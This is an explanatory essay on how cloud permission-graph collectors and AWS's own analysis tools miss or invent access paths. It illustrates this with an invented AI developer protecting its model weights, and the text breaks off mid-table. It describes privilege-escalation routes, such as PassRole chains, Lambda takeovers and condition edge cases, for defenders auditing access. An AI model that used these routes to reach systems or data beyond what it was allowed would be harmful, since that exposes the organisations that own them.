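# Blind spots of API-based enumeration of cloud permissions

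## How collectors turn API answers into a permission graph

API-based enumeration of cloud permissions is a way to find out who can reach what in a cloud environment. A program called a collector queries the provider's management APIs (interfaces through which software sends requests to other software) and assembles the answers into a permission graph. The graph's nodes are identities and resources, and each edge means that one identity can act on a resource or become another identity. Security teams search the graph for routes to sensitive data. For an AI developer, that data includes model weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. The method has blind spots because some routes that exist in the cloud are missing from the graph. The graph can also contain routes that the cloud would block.

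Teams draw a graph instead of reading policies one at a time because access often runs through several steps. SpecterOps, the security company behind several of these tools, argues in its product announcement *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) that most tools check whether a policy is too permissive or a storage bucket is public, whereas an intruder cares whether the machine or function they already control leads to something valuable. NCC Group, a security consultancy, gives a simple example in its collector's documentation, in which a user has no permission to read a stored file but can start a virtual machine that does. Checking only the user's own permissions for file access would miss this route.

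### One bucket and the rules around it

A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) holds one or more accounts, each with its own resources and identities. Suppose one account contains a bucket, a storage container in AWS's S3 service, that holds model weights. Any identity that can send requests to the bucket is a principal. Some principals are users, and others are roles, which a person, program or machine assumes temporarily to use the role's permissions.

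Two kinds of policy can let a principal read the bucket. An identity-based policy is attached to the principal and lists what it may do, and a resource-based policy is attached to the bucket and lists who may use it. Within one account, either is enough. AWS's *Identity-based policies and resource-based policies* gives the example of a user named Zhang, who has no identity-based policies but has full access to one resource because the policy on that resource allows it. A collector that read only the policies on users would show Zhang with no access. If the principal and the bucket are in different accounts, both kinds of policy must allow the request. An explicit deny in either kind overrides every allow. S3 also supports access control lists, which work independently of policies, so "grant" here means any stored record that gives a principal access to a resource, whether or not it is a policy.

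Companies usually group their accounts into an organization and set limits above the individual account. In AWS, a service control policy caps what principals in the member accounts can do, and a resource control policy caps what anyone can do to the resources in those accounts. Neither grants access. A principal's effective permissions are the actions it can take after AWS combines every applicable policy, limit and condition.

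The two organization-level limits, service control policies and resource control policies, restrict different sets of principals. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes a bucket in account A whose policy grants access to users from account B, which is outside the organization. A service control policy on account A doesn't restrict those users because it applies only to A's own principals. According to AWS's comparison of the two policy types, a resource control policy can block them. Service control policies also have no effect on the organization's management account, which administrators use to manage the other accounts.

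Even a collector that reads all these documents correctly may not be able to determine whether a request will succeed. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes an AWS permission as the answer to whether a particular principal can perform a particular action on a particular resource in a particular request context. The context includes the caller's network address and whether they used multi-factor authentication, facts that do not exist until someone makes the request.

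The control plane consists of the APIs that manage and describe resources, for example by creating a bucket or attaching a policy to a role. Reading a file in the bucket uses the data plane, the interfaces that carry the contents. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* makes the same distinction for Azure, where a customer creates a storage account through the control plane and reads and writes data through the data plane. Collectors work almost entirely on the control plane. They read the rules about the bucket and infer who could open it, without testing the inference. The customer may not have a record to test it against either, because CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, keeps control-plane events by default but logs object reads only if the customer enables this, at extra cost.

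Azure uses different names for much of this. A subscription is roughly equivalent to an AWS account, and Entra ID is the directory of users, groups and applications. Azure usually grants access to manage resources through a role assignment, which links a principal, a role (a bundle of permissions) and a scope. An assignment at a high scope applies to everything below it.

### Four collectors

Cartography is an open-source Python tool, now a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project. It copies assets and relationships from more than 30 platforms, including AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes, into a graph database. Many of its edges record configuration facts. In Cartography's *AWS Schema*, for example, one edge means that a user belongs to a group and another that a role trusts a principal. Fewer edges represent permissions on resources. Cartography draws only the permission edges listed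 in a configuration file, on the grounds that calculating and storing every permission is infeasible. The defaults include read access to S3. Cartography reached version 0.137.0 in June 2026.

NCC Group's PMapper (Principal Mapper) covers only AWS. Its nodes are users and roles, and an edge means that one can obtain the other's credentials. Queries combine these edges with a simulation of AWS's authorization rules that runs on the analyst's machine. Steringer's *Tool Release* (2021) announced support for organization-level limits and for the resource-based policies of four services (storage buckets, encryption keys, notification topics and message queues). PMapper's weak point is maintenance, since NCC Group's *Releases* stops at version 1.1.5 and ramimac.me's *An AWS IAM Security Tooling Reference [2024]* (2024) already pointed readers to a more recently maintained fork (a copy that someone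 else develops). Fennerr's *PMapper*, one such fork, adds data from Identity Center, an AWS service for assigning people to accounts.

AzureHound gathers data for BloodHound, SpecterOps' program for storing and searching attack paths. It reads identity data from Microsoft Graph, and data on subscriptions, virtual machines, key vaults and other infrastructure from Azure Resource Manager. SpecterOps' *Keeping a Short Leash* lists 17 endpoints (addresses for particular kinds of request) for each API. BloodHound creates edges from facts such as group membership, application ownership and role assignments, each of which can give one principal control over something else. AzureHound also requests data on storage accounts and their containers, although BloodHound has no node for them.

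AWSHound, the newest of the four, is a free collector that SpecterOps published in August 2026 to feed AWS data into BloodHound. Most of its edges are capabilities, with names that indicate the API call behind them, and it evaluates policies and limits offline before it draws one. The graph also includes weaker facts. For example, a role's trust policy may name a user who lacks permission to assume the role. AWSHound records the trust as one kind of edge and a usable combination of trust and permission as another, and path searches use only the second. They use 36 of its 156 kinds of edge in total.

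### A collection run, step by step

The tools differ in detail, but a run follows much the same order in each.

1. The collector authenticates. It needs an identity of its own with read access. Cartography's *AWS Configuration* recommends AWS's ready-made SecurityAudit policy. AzureHound needs eight permissions in Microsoft Graph and a custom Azure role with 16 read actions.

2. It establishes which accounts to read. In one setup that Cartography documents, engineers create a role in every account, let a central account assume it, and write an entry for each account into a configuration file. AWSHound can instead fetch the list of active accounts from the organization. A newly opened account then joins the list automatically, though AWSHound still needs a role there that it can assume.

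3. It lists principals and their policies. In AWS one call returns most of the identity side. AWS's *GetAccountAuthorizationDetails* describes the result as a snapshot of users, groups, roles and policies, and it includes each role's trust policy, the resource-based policy that determines who may assume the role. The answer comes in pages, of 100 items by default and 1,000 at most. A page can be short even when more items remain, so the collector has to check a truncation flag every time. In Azure the same work takes many more requests: AzureHound lists the groups, then asks for the members and owners of each.

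4. It lists resources of the kinds it covers. AWSHound has nine collection modules, and six of them run separately in every selected region. The S3 module is the only one that is off by default, because it is usually the most expensive. A default run therefore lists no buckets.

5. It reads the policies on those resources. For a bucket, AWSHound requests the bucket policy, the access control list, the settings that block public access and the ownership controls. For an encryption key it requests the key policy and any separate grants. The large identity call in step 3 returns none of these.

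6. It derives edges. Cartography compares policies with its list of permissions to map, PMapper simulates requests between principals, and AWSHound evaluates candidate actions against candidate resources. On one organization with over 500 accounts, AWSHound produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges in roughly 15 minutes of processing.

7. An analyst searches for paths, typically from a principal that an intruder might plausibly control to a resource worth protecting.

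### Where edges get lost

The graph can omit access that exists (a missing edge) or show access that the provider would refuse (a false edge). An analyst who doubts a false edge can check the policies behind it, but nothing in the graph prompts anyone to look for a missing one.

An edge can drop out at four points in a run, and each calls for a different repair.

A grant may be missing from the graph because the collector never requested it. AWSHound does not collect Identity Center assignments and never connects to the API of a Kubernetes cluster, where a second system of permissions applies. Cartography, as described above, draws only permission edges that its file lists. In these cases the run still finishes normally, so only someone who knows the tool's coverage will know what is missing.

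A request can also return an incomplete answer. When AWSHound cannot enter one of an organization's accounts, it logs the failure and continues. But if an administrator assigns AzureHound's role on a single subscription instead of at the top of the hierarchy, the tool cannot see resources elsewhere, and SpecterOps warns that the log will contain no error. This is a silent absence, meaning that a resource or field is missing from the collected data and no error records the gap. Microsoft Graph may likewise report success while omitting properties that the collector lacks permission to see, so SpecterOps compared the complete output of two AzureHound runs, one with broad permissions and one with narrow permissions, before recommending the narrow set.

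Even a collector that holds every relevant document may combine them wrongly when it evaluates permissions. PMapper's release notes record several such mistakes in a tool that people were already using. Version 1.1.1 corrected how the simulation included policies on groups, version 1.1.3 fixed a missing edge for access through existing Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand), and version 1.1.5 fixed the handling of deny statements in group policies. Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* reports a broader weakness in existing graph tools: many simply looked for a permission in a principal's identity-based policies and ignored the surrounding context. The firm had some interest in this finding, since it was explaining why it had built its own tool, but SpecterOps describes the same error. In its example, a deployment role's policy lets it hand a powerful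 role to a new function, but its permissions boundary, which is a ceiling on what one principal can do, omits that action. A tool that read only the policy would report an escalation that AWS would refuse.

Finally, the grant may have changed after the collector read it. Each part of a snapshot is only current as of the request that fetched it, and a large run spreads its requests over time. If an administrator adds a principal to the bucket policy an hour after the collector reads it, the graph will lack that edge until the next run.

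The same four failures produce false edges when they affect a limit instead of a grant. For example, AWSHound can build a graph without its Organizations module, but it then has no organization-level limits to apply, so the graph can show access that those limits block.

### An invented developer

Quillfen is an invented AI developer whose layout puts these failures in one concrete setting. Its AWS accounts belong to a single organization. Four places matter:

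- The weights account contains the bucket with the finished weights. A key in AWS's Key Management Service encrypts them, so a reader needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the bucket.
- The training account runs a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines under software that distributes programs among them. Training jobs on the cluster assume an AWS role in order to read and write weights.
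- An Azure subscription holds a second copy of the weights in a storage account, from which Quillfen serves some of its customers.
- An outside vendor tests Quillfen's models from its own AWS account, which is not part of the organization. The bucket policy and the key policy both name a role in the vendor's account.

PMapper and AWSHound can read the two AWS accounts but not the Azure subscription, and AzureHound can read only the subscription. Cartography can connect to all of Quillfen's platforms. Quillfen has no right to read the vendor's account. Quillfen's collectors can find the vendor's role in the bucket policy, and if a role trusts an account outside the scope of the run, Cartography can mark that account as foreign. But only the vendor can read the policies that determine which of its employees and machines can assume the role in the bucket policy.

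## Three views of how far a permission graph can be trusted

Practitioners disagree about how much gaps like the one around Quillfen's vendor matter. The people who build collectors think an incomplete graph is well worth acting on. AWS offers its own analysis, built by engineers who can see how its authorization works. Daniel Grzelak spent a couple of months auditing AWS's sharing features and concluded, in *I lost my mind doing an AWS external access review*, that nobody inside an account can prove that no outsider has access to it.

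### Chains that a policy review misses

SpecterOps bases its argument on its staff's security assessments, in which nearly every real attack route through AWS followed the same pattern. An intruder starts as an ordinary user, takes over a small program that the user is allowed to update, uses that program's role to reach a virtual machine, and ends up in another account. No single permission in the chain looks dangerous, so a reviewer who judges each policy separately will approve them all.

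To show the effect, SpecterOps built a demonstration organization and planted a route in it. The route starts with a user in the development account whose only policy allows changes to functions tagged as development code. It runs through a build machine, a staging account and a production account, and ends in the organization's management account. Several steps have a condition, such as a required tag, that a reviewer would take for sensible scoping. Because the route was planted, the demonstration does not show how common such routes are, though SpecterOps reports having seen each step in real environments.

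Permissions can also combine within one principal. The rights to create roles, attach policies to them and assume them may each be of little use alone, but a principal with all three can become an administrator. AWSHound draws this combination as a single edge to the account, so nobody has to find it by reading the policies.

Nobody can do this work by hand in a large organization. SpecterOps estimates that a mid-size organization has tens of thousands of principals across dozens or hundreds of accounts, and the chains worth finding are three or four steps long. It also argues that the organizations with the greatest need, such as a company with 40 accounts and a security team of one or two, usually can't afford a commercial platform. That team's only realistic alternative to a free, incomplete graph is to have no graph.

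On this view, the gaps are unfinished engineering. SpecterOps plans to add Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, along with two container services and a build service. Cartography's users can add permissions to its configuration file, and PMapper's developers fixed several evaluation mistakes from one release to the next. AWSHound currently evaluates encryption keys only for principals in the key's own account, a limit that a later release could remove. This limit matters for Quillfen because, if the training role belongs to the training account, the graph has no edge from that role to the key that protects the weights, even though the training jobs need the key.

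Someone has to do the engineering work, though, and NCC Group has stopped releasing new versions of PMapper while AWS keeps changing. According to Grzelak, AWS added a new way to write policies on Lambda functions as recently as August 2026. SpecterOps asks users to report any path they don't believe, which helps with false edges but not with missing ones. An incomplete graph is better than no graph only if the team using it doesn't assume that a missing path means no access.

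### Asking AWS instead

AWS allows or denies each request to its services, so a team could query AWS about access instead of reconstructing the rules from copies. Two AWS tools support such queries, the policy simulator and IAM Access Analyzer (IAM is AWS's system for identities and permissions).

The policy simulator evaluates individual requests. AWS's *SimulatePrincipalPolicy* documents the call behind it. The customer names one user, group or role and lists some actions and resources, and AWS returns a decision for each combination without performing any of them. One of AWS's examples simulates a user named Arnav writing to a bucket in another account. The bucket policy allows the request but Arnav's own policy does not, so the simulator returns a denial and shows the decision from each type of policy.

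SpecterOps calls the simulator the right idea but objects that each call evaluates one action for one principal. This slightly understates what the simulator can do, because a call can cover many actions and resources. But each call is still limited to one principal, and the simulator doesn't search for chains.

The simulator also leaves out much of what determines real access. The call does not fetch a resource's policy, so the customer has to supply it. When the principal is a role, as it is for Quillfen's training jobs, the simulator can't include a resource-based policy at all. If the role and the bucket are in different accounts, access depends on both of their policies, but the simulator can evaluate only the role's.

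AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* adds that the simulator evaluates service control policies but not resource control policies. Results can also differ from live behavior when several resource-based policies apply to one resource, or when a principal uses one role to assume another. The customer must supply most facts about the request, such as its network address. AWS recommends checking the results against the live environment.

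Access Analyzer works on whole policies. Trying requests one by one can never settle who has access, because policies match names by pattern and the possible names are practically unlimited. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, the program AWS built to get around this. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula that is true of exactly those requests the policy allows, then passes the formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (All Things Distributed, 2019) describes an SMT solver as a tool that automatically proves or disproves formulas about things like constants and strings.

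Let P(r) be the formula for any request r, and let T be the set of principals that the customer trusts. The solver looks for an r that makes P(r) true and whose principal is outside T. If it finds one, r is an example of a request that the policy allows from an outsider. If it proves that none exists, the policy admits no outsider, regardless of their name or where they connect from. The same method can compare two versions of a policy. The new version N allows something that the old version O did not if and only if some request satisfies N(r) but not O(r).

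Suppose Quillfen's administrator wants to admit the vendor's testing roles, whose names all begin with "eval-", and writes a rule that matches the pattern but leaves out the vendor's account number. The rule then admits a role with such a name in any AWS account. Testing the vendor's roles and a few unrelated ones would give the expected answer every time. The solver would find the mistake, because a role called "eval-x" in a stranger's account satisfies the formula.

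Customers do not have to write these queries. Access Analyzer runs increasingly specific queries through Zelkova. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues) describes the output as a compact set of statements about who has access. Customers then decide which statements match what they intended, according to the AWS talk *Access Control Verification for Everyone*.

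A proof of this kind covers only the documents in the formula. Earlier work formalized policies individually, but real decisions combine several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (2025), by Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, all at AWS, therefore formalizes how the types of policy interact. According to the summary in *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026), their tool handles identity-based and resource-based policies, permissions boundaries, and both kinds of organization-level limit.

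It is still a model of the engine. AWS's engineers can compare their model with the engine itself, while outside developers have only documentation and experiments. But even AWS's own tools can diverge from the engine, as the simulator's documented differences from live behavior show.

### What Access Analyzer covers

For external access findings, the customer chooses a zone of trust, either one account or the whole organization. Access Analyzer then reports each resource in the zone that a principal outside the zone can reach, and ignores sharing within the zone. It reports what the policies allow, whether or not anyone has used the access. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that when the tool can't determine whether outside access is possible, it reports a finding that may be a false positive, to minimize false negatives.

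AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists 15 resource types for external findings, the same number Grzelak counted in August 2026. Internal findings, which concern principals inside the zone, cover six of those types.

| Resource type | External | Internal | What AWS says it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets | Yes | Yes | Policies on access points (separate entrances to a bucket) in other accounts |
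| S3 directory buckets | Yes | Yes | The same |
| Roles | Yes | No | |
| Encryption keys | Yes | No | Keys whose policy stops the analyzer from reading them |
| Lambda functions and layers | Yes | No | Policies on aliases and on specific versions |
| Message queues | Yes | No | |
| Notification topics | Yes | No | |
| Secrets in Secrets Manager | Yes | No | |
| Disk snapshots | Yes | No | |
| Database snapshots | Yes | Yes | Access set on the database itself |
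| Database cluster snapshots | Yes | Yes | Clusters shared through Resource Access Manager, a separate sharing service |
| Container image repositories | Yes | No | |
| EFS shared file systems | Yes | No | |
| DynamoDB streams | Yes | Yes | |
| DynamoDB tables | Yes | Yes | |

The same page understates what the analyzer reads by describing it as limited to resource-based policies. As Grzelak points out, it also reads bucket access control lists, grants on encryption keys and lists of the accounts a customer has shared a snapshot with.

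The analyzer reports some of its exclusions. If a key's policy denies the analyzer access, the customer gets an error finding. If a bucket delegates access to an access point in another account, the analyzer reports the delegation even though it can't read the access point's policy. A policy on a Lambda alias produces no finding. AWS also excludes its own service principals, the identities that its services use. An analyzer covers only the region where the customer enabled it, and its findings lag behind policy changes, usually by up to 30 minutes but sometimes longer.

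Access Analyzer does not cover resource types outside the 15. Grzelak's inventory lists two of these, virtual machine images and custom models in Bedrock, as resources that a customer can share with another account. Either could contain a developer's weights.

AWS (2025) added internal access findings to show who within an organization can reach a resource. The customer selects the resources, and AWS evaluates the principals' policies, the resources' policies, permissions boundaries and both kinds of organization-level limit. AWSHound attempts much the same calculation offline. AWS charges for every resource it monitors this way, and it can't produce internal findings for an organization with more than 70,000 principals. SpecterOps estimates that a mid-size organization has tens of thousands of principals, so some large ones will exceed the limit.

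For Quillfen, internal findings would cover the bucket that holds the weights but not the bucket's encryption key, nor any disk snapshot, shared file system or container image that holds another copy of the weights.

AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes external and internal findings together as "a comprehensive analysis of all possible access to a particular resource". This can't be right for nine of the 15 resource types, because they have no internal findings. For the other six, it depends on what counts as access. AWS describes an access path as a combination of policies that lets a principal reach a resource. If a virtual machine's role can read the bucket, an internal finding will identify the role. Under AWS's definition, the finding need not identify a user who can start a machine with that role. Starting such a machine is the route in NCC Group's example, and collectors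 are designed to find routes of this kind.

A team could therefore use Access Analyzer to determine which principals can open the bucket, and a graph to look for ways to become one of them.

### Grants that the owner cannot see

Grzelak works for Plerion, a cloud security company, and started with a manager's request to find out who outside the company had access to its AWS accounts. Grzelak listed every AWS service that can share something with an outsider, filled a test account with deliberately shared resources and recorded what the APIs returned. The sharing mechanisms fell into seven groups, and policies on roles and on resources account for only two of them.

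For some grants, AWS's APIs don't show the account owner who has access. If an employee gives an access key to a vendor, the account has a record of the key but not of who holds it. Clusters running Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, can keep their own access rules, and AWS has no API that returns them. To read those rules, an auditor has to connect to each cluster as a Kafka client.

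In other cases, the relevant record belongs to someone else. Lake Formation, a service that controls access to large collections of data, lets an owner allow another account to pass access on. The owner's records show that permission but not who received access through it. If an outsider has copied a shared snapshot, they own the copy, and withdrawing the share doesn't affect it.

The provider-side tools do not solve this problem. Access Analyzer may report that an outside account can reach a bucket, but AWS gives it no information about the users, roles or limits in that account, partly to protect the other customer's privacy. The collector builders' confidence in engineering is not warranted here. SpecterOps can write more modules, but none will show Quillfen who can assume its vendor's role, because AWS deliberately withholds that information.

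Grzelak's conclusion concerns access from outside, so it doesn't count against a graph of routes between Quillfen's own identities. It also concerns proof, and a list that falls short of proof can still be useful. Grzelak eventually gave the manager an answer, and recommends learning all seven mechanisms, querying every service for what it has shared, and keeping a list of the calls that return misleading results.

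Some of the unknowns are also worse than others. Quillfen can't see who uses the vendor's role, but it can see that the role has access and can remove that access. The stray access key is harder to deal with, because its record looks the same no matter who holds the key.

### Commercial interests

SpecterOps gives AWSHound away but sells an enterprise edition of BloodHound, and its announcement invites enterprise customers to apply for a beta of the AWS features. Grzelak's article ends by presenting Plerion's product for listing access grants, which covers four of the seven groups. Plerion's documentation lists resource types that Access Analyzer lacks, such as event buses and Kafka clusters, so the company benefits if readers decide AWS's tool is too narrow. AWS sells the platform and benefits when customers believe they can fully control access to it.

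These interests matter less when a party reports facts that count against its own product or that others can check. AWS publishes Access Analyzer's exclusions, SpecterOps lists what AWSHound's modules fail to collect, and Grzelak shows many of the commands with their output, so a reader with a test account can rerun them. I would be more suspicious of AWS's word "comprehensive" and of Grzelak's statement that no tool could answer the manager's question at the time, since Grzelak's employer now sells a tool for that purpose.

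### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Can a program outside AWS combine policies correctly? SpecterOps thinks it can, with allowances for conditions that only a live request can settle. The case for AWS's tools assumes that the people who run the real engine will model it better.

2. Can an account's owner read every grant? Collector builders treat an unread grant as a module that nobody has written yet. Grzelak holds that for some grants no such module is possible.

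3. Do the rules on the control plane show who can read the data? In Grzelak's test of Lake Formation, a role in a second account could not read a stored file directly but obtained its contents by running a database query. Lake Formation kept the permission in its own records, not in a bucket policy.

4. Can a team tell a complete run from an incomplete one? Engineers can repair only the gaps they know about, and AzureHound can miss whole subscriptions without logging an error.

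5. How quickly does the answer go out of date? A collector's snapshot starts to age as soon as the run begins. Access Analyzer keeps checking, but it too needs time to register a change.

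## Can policies be evaluated correctly offline?

Even after a collector has read every policy that affects Quillfen's weights, the graph will contain wrong edges if the tool combines those policies differently from AWS. AWS publishes the general rule for combining them, and a program on an analyst's machine can apply it. The difficulties come from exceptions that vary by service and from conditions that nobody can check until someone makes a request.

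### The decision as a formula

AWS (2025) documents how its enforcement code examines a request. The process amounts to this formula:

allowed = (not D) and R and S and G

D is true if any applicable policy explicitly denies the request. R is true if the resource control policies allow it, S is true if the service control policies allow it, and G is true if the remaining policies add up to a grant. For a resource with no policy of its own, G depends only on the principal:

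G = I and B and T

I stands for the principal's identity-based policies, including those of a user's groups. B stands for the permissions boundary, and T for the session policy, an optional limit that a program can set when it assumes a role. A missing grant counts as false, but a missing limit counts as true, so B is true for a role with no boundary.

S has several parts, because administrators can attach service control policies to the whole organization, a unit within it or one account. AWSHound merges the policies at each level and checks that every level allows the action.

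Policies often use patterns instead of listing each action. Security Risk Advisors counts almost 200 actions that match "ec2:Describe*". AWSHound expands such patterns using a built-in list of AWS actions. AWS keeps adding actions, so an old copy of AWSHound could miss access that depends on a newer action.

A single API call can also require several decisions. Dahan (2022), in *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation*, gives the example of starting a virtual machine. AWS evaluates the machine, its disk image, its subnet and several other resources separately, and all must pass. A tool that checked only the machine could draw an edge for a request that AWS would refuse because of the subnet.

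### A permission that a boundary removes

SpecterOps' ci-deploy-role, the deployment role mentioned earlier as a source of false edges, shows how much B can matter. Its identity-based policy allows three actions on every resource: creating a Lambda function, updating a function's code, and iam:PassRole, which lets it pass another role to a service. If only this policy applied, the role could create a function that runs as the more powerful lambda-admin-role.

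The role's permissions boundary contains the two Lambda actions and two logging actions.

| Action | Identity-based policy | Boundary | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| lambda:CreateFunction | Allows | Allows | Yes |
| lambda:UpdateFunctionCode | Allows | Allows | Yes |
| iam:PassRole | Allows | Silent | No |
| logs:CreateLogGroup | Silent | Allows | No |
| logs:PutLogEvents | Silent | Allows | No |

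AWS would refuse to let ci-deploy-role pass the role because its permissions boundary doesn't allow iam:PassRole, so an edge based on the identity-based policy alone is false. Neither document contains a deny statement, so a reviewer who searched for one would not find the reason. AWSHound leaves the edge out because it counts only permissions that both documents allow. SpecterOps says the edge would appear on the next run if an administrator added iam:PassRole to the boundary.

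Even with the boundary, ci-deploy-role can change the code of existing functions, and that code runs with each function's own role. If a function already runs as lambda-admin-role, ci-deploy-role has a real route to that role, and AWSHound has other edges to represent it.

### Buckets: who the policy names

AWSHound checks only identity-based policies for virtual machines, deployment stacks and Kubernetes clusters. Buckets, functions, roles and encryption keys have their own policies, and AWS does not combine all of these with identity-based policies in the same way.

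Let Q be true if a bucket's policy allows the request. When the principal and the bucket are in different accounts, both sides must agree:

G = I and B and T and Q

Within one account, AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* gives the rule that an allow in either the identity-based policy or the resource-based policy is enough. SpecterOps describes AWSHound as applying the same rule to buckets and Lambda functions. The rule is slightly too permissive, because the way a bucket policy identifies the caller determines which other policies must also allow the request.

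Dahan reports an explanation two AWS employees gave at a 2022 conference. When a program uses a role, AWS recognizes several principals at once: the account, the role, and the session, which is one temporary use of the role. AWS checks different policies against each of them. A bucket policy that directly names the session bypasses more of these checks than one that names the account.

| The bucket policy names | Identity-based policy | Boundary | Session policy |
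|---|---|---|---|
| The account | Must allow | Must allow | Must allow |
| A role | Not needed | Must allow | Must allow |
| One session of a role | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| A user | Not needed | Not needed | Does not normally apply |
| Everyone, with a condition selecting one role | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

These rules hold within one account, and explicit denies and organization-level limits apply in every row.

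Suppose Quillfen's bucket policy names a role in the weights account, and that role's boundary omits S3. AWS will refuse the role's requests, but a tool that took "either side is enough" literally would show access. If an administrator then rewrites the policy to allow everyone, on the condition that the caller is that same role, the boundary no longer blocks it. To get both cases right, an evaluator has to record how the policy identifies the role as well as which role it is.

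Quillfen can't read the vendor's policies, so half of the cross-account formula is unknown for the vendor's role. A tool that treated the unknown half as a denial would hide access that the vendor may well have.

### Role assumption: a likely missing edge

A principal can assume a role only if the role's trust policy allows it. An administrator's identity-based policy, however broad, can't substitute for that permission. AWSHound goes further and always requires permission from both the trust policy and the caller's identity-based policy, even when both principals belong to the same account.

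AWS's *How to use trust policies with IAM roles* describes an exception in which a principal does not need its own permission to assume a role in the same account if the role's trust policy names that principal directly. If AWSHound's code follows SpecterOps's published rule, it will omit a usable edge in this case.

The consequences for a path search could be serious, since a route often depends on one role assumption. However, the graph still contains the evidence in the trust edges that AWSHound's path searches ignore. A defender can list these edges, pick out those where the trust policy names a principal in the role's own account, and check each by hand.

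If the trust policy names the whole account instead, the principals in it need their own permission. SpecterOps points out that such a policy can also extend trust to principals created after the policy.

Permissions boundaries also complicate evaluation because they work differently for buckets and roles. In the table above, a bucket policy that names a user grants access even if the user's boundary doesn't mention the action. For role assumption, AWS's *Update a role trust policy* advises that the boundary must allow the action even if the trust policy names the user. A programmer who applied the S3 rule to roles would therefore introduce a new error.

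AWS also sometimes changes its rules, and maintainers of an offline evaluator have to notice every change. For example, a role used to trust itself implicitly, until AWS ended that behavior. That change should rarely affect a search, because an outdated self-trust edge only leads from a role back to itself.

### Encryption keys: the key policy comes first

With encryption keys, an allow on the identity side is never enough by itself. Dahan notes that even a role with AWS's ready-made administrator policy can't use a key whose policy gives it no access. AWSHound evaluates a key in three layers and stops at the first that matches:

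1. The key policy may match the request directly. That settles the answer, with a deny taking precedence over an allow.
2. The key policy may delegate authority to the account as a whole. The principal's identity-based policies then decide.
3. A separate grant on the key may authorize particular operations. AWSHound keeps the grant's constraints on the edge.

Besides the limit to principals in the key's own account, AWSHound can also miss edges when the collector could not obtain a key's policy. According to SpecterOps, AWSHound then treats that policy as giving nobody access.

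An analyst who searched for principals with edges to both Quillfen's bucket and its key would miss the training role and the vendor's role, even though Quillfen deliberately gave both access. Until SpecterOps adds edges across accounts, someone has to read the key policy and its grants directly.

### Conditions and the third truth value

Some policy conditions depend on facts about the request, such as the caller's network address. These conditions can't be resolved to true or false offline, so AWSHound uses a third value, unknown. Conditions on Azure role assignments raise a similar problem.

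The standard arithmetic for three truth values assigns 0 to false, ½ to unknown and 1 to true. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. If I is unknown, "I and B" is false when B is false and unknown when B is true. When the result is unknown, the tool has to decide whether to draw an edge.

AWSHound keeps an allow that it can't disprove and drops a deny that it can't confirm. The opposite policy would make the opposite mistakes.

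| Statement with an unknown condition | AWSHound's choice | Possible error | Opposite choice | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Count it | False edge, if no real request meets the condition | Ignore it | Missing edge, if some request does |
| Deny | Ignore it | False edge, if the deny always applies | Count it | Missing edge, if some request escapes it |

If Quillfen's bucket policy denied requests from outside the company's network, AWSHound would ignore the deny and draw an edge showing that the training role can read the bucket. That edge would be correct for an intruder who controls a machine on the network, but false for one who uses stolen credentials from somewhere else. Always applying the deny would remove the edge for both, including the intruder who could read the weights.

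AWSHound stores the conditions on the edge, so an analyst can see what would have to be true for the step to work. SpecterOps accepts that the resulting paths are hypothetical. This is the better choice for a team looking for routes to weights.

Security Risk Advisors handles doubtful relationships differently in Neph, its graph tool. When a trust policy names a principal but a condition might block it, Neph can draw a "lead", an edge marked for a person to check. The analyst then runs a local policy simulator with the details of a specific request. This keeps unverified relationships separate from tested ones but requires more manual work. Neph was still an alpha release in November 2025.

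Three-valued logic doesn't capture how conditions relate to each other. Suppose one statement allows access only from the office network and another denies access from anywhere except a separate VPN. No request can pass both. An evaluator that considers each condition separately will mark both as unknown, and under AWSHound's rule it will draw an edge for access that AWS would always refuse. A solver like the one AWS uses in Zelkova can find the contradiction because it represents the address as a single variable in both conditions.

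Some facts in the collected data can change when a request is made. For example, a policy may require a principal to have a certain tag, and a collector can read the tags stored on a role. But according to AWS's guide to trust policies, a tag set while assuming the role takes precedence over the stored one. An evaluator that checked only the stored value might mark the condition as false and miss an edge.

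A fact can also be absent altogether. Dahan describes a bucket policy that lets anyone write to a bucket if all values of the caller's role identifier match one role. Anonymous callers have no role identifier, and a condition on all members of an empty list is true, so the policy lets the public write to the bucket. An evaluator that treated the absent identifier as a failed match would miss this public access.

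### Evidence on accuracy

AWSHound's run on over 500 accounts shows that offline evaluation can handle a large organization. Building the edges took 13 minutes, which was most of the processing time.

These figures measure speed and size. SpecterOps' announcement doesn't compare the edges with decisions by AWS. With 10.5 million edges, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 10,500 false ones, and the total doesn't show how many edges are missing.

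SpecterOps claims that false positives are "near zero" for the AWS evaluator in its commercial product, again without giving a figure or a test. The claim depends partly on what counts as a false positive. If no real request can meet an edge's condition, one person might call the edge a false positive while another might call it a correctly labeled possibility.

The comparison in Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* is more useful as a test, although it dates from September 2021. Bishop Fox, a security company, created a deliberately insecure AWS environment for practicing privilege escalation, which means gaining more permissions than an administrator intended. For each known escalation route, the environment has a user and a role that can follow it. It also includes traps, such as a dangerous permission that a second policy denies, and routes that are easy to overlook, such as one that needs permissions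 from two policies.

Bishop Fox compared four tools: the graph tools PMapper and AWSPX; Cloudsplaining, which reviews policies one at a time; and a scanning module in Pacu, a toolkit for penetration testers. The last row below counts routes in their simplest form, out of the 31 Bishop Fox listed.

| | PMapper | AWSPX | Cloudsplaining | Pacu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
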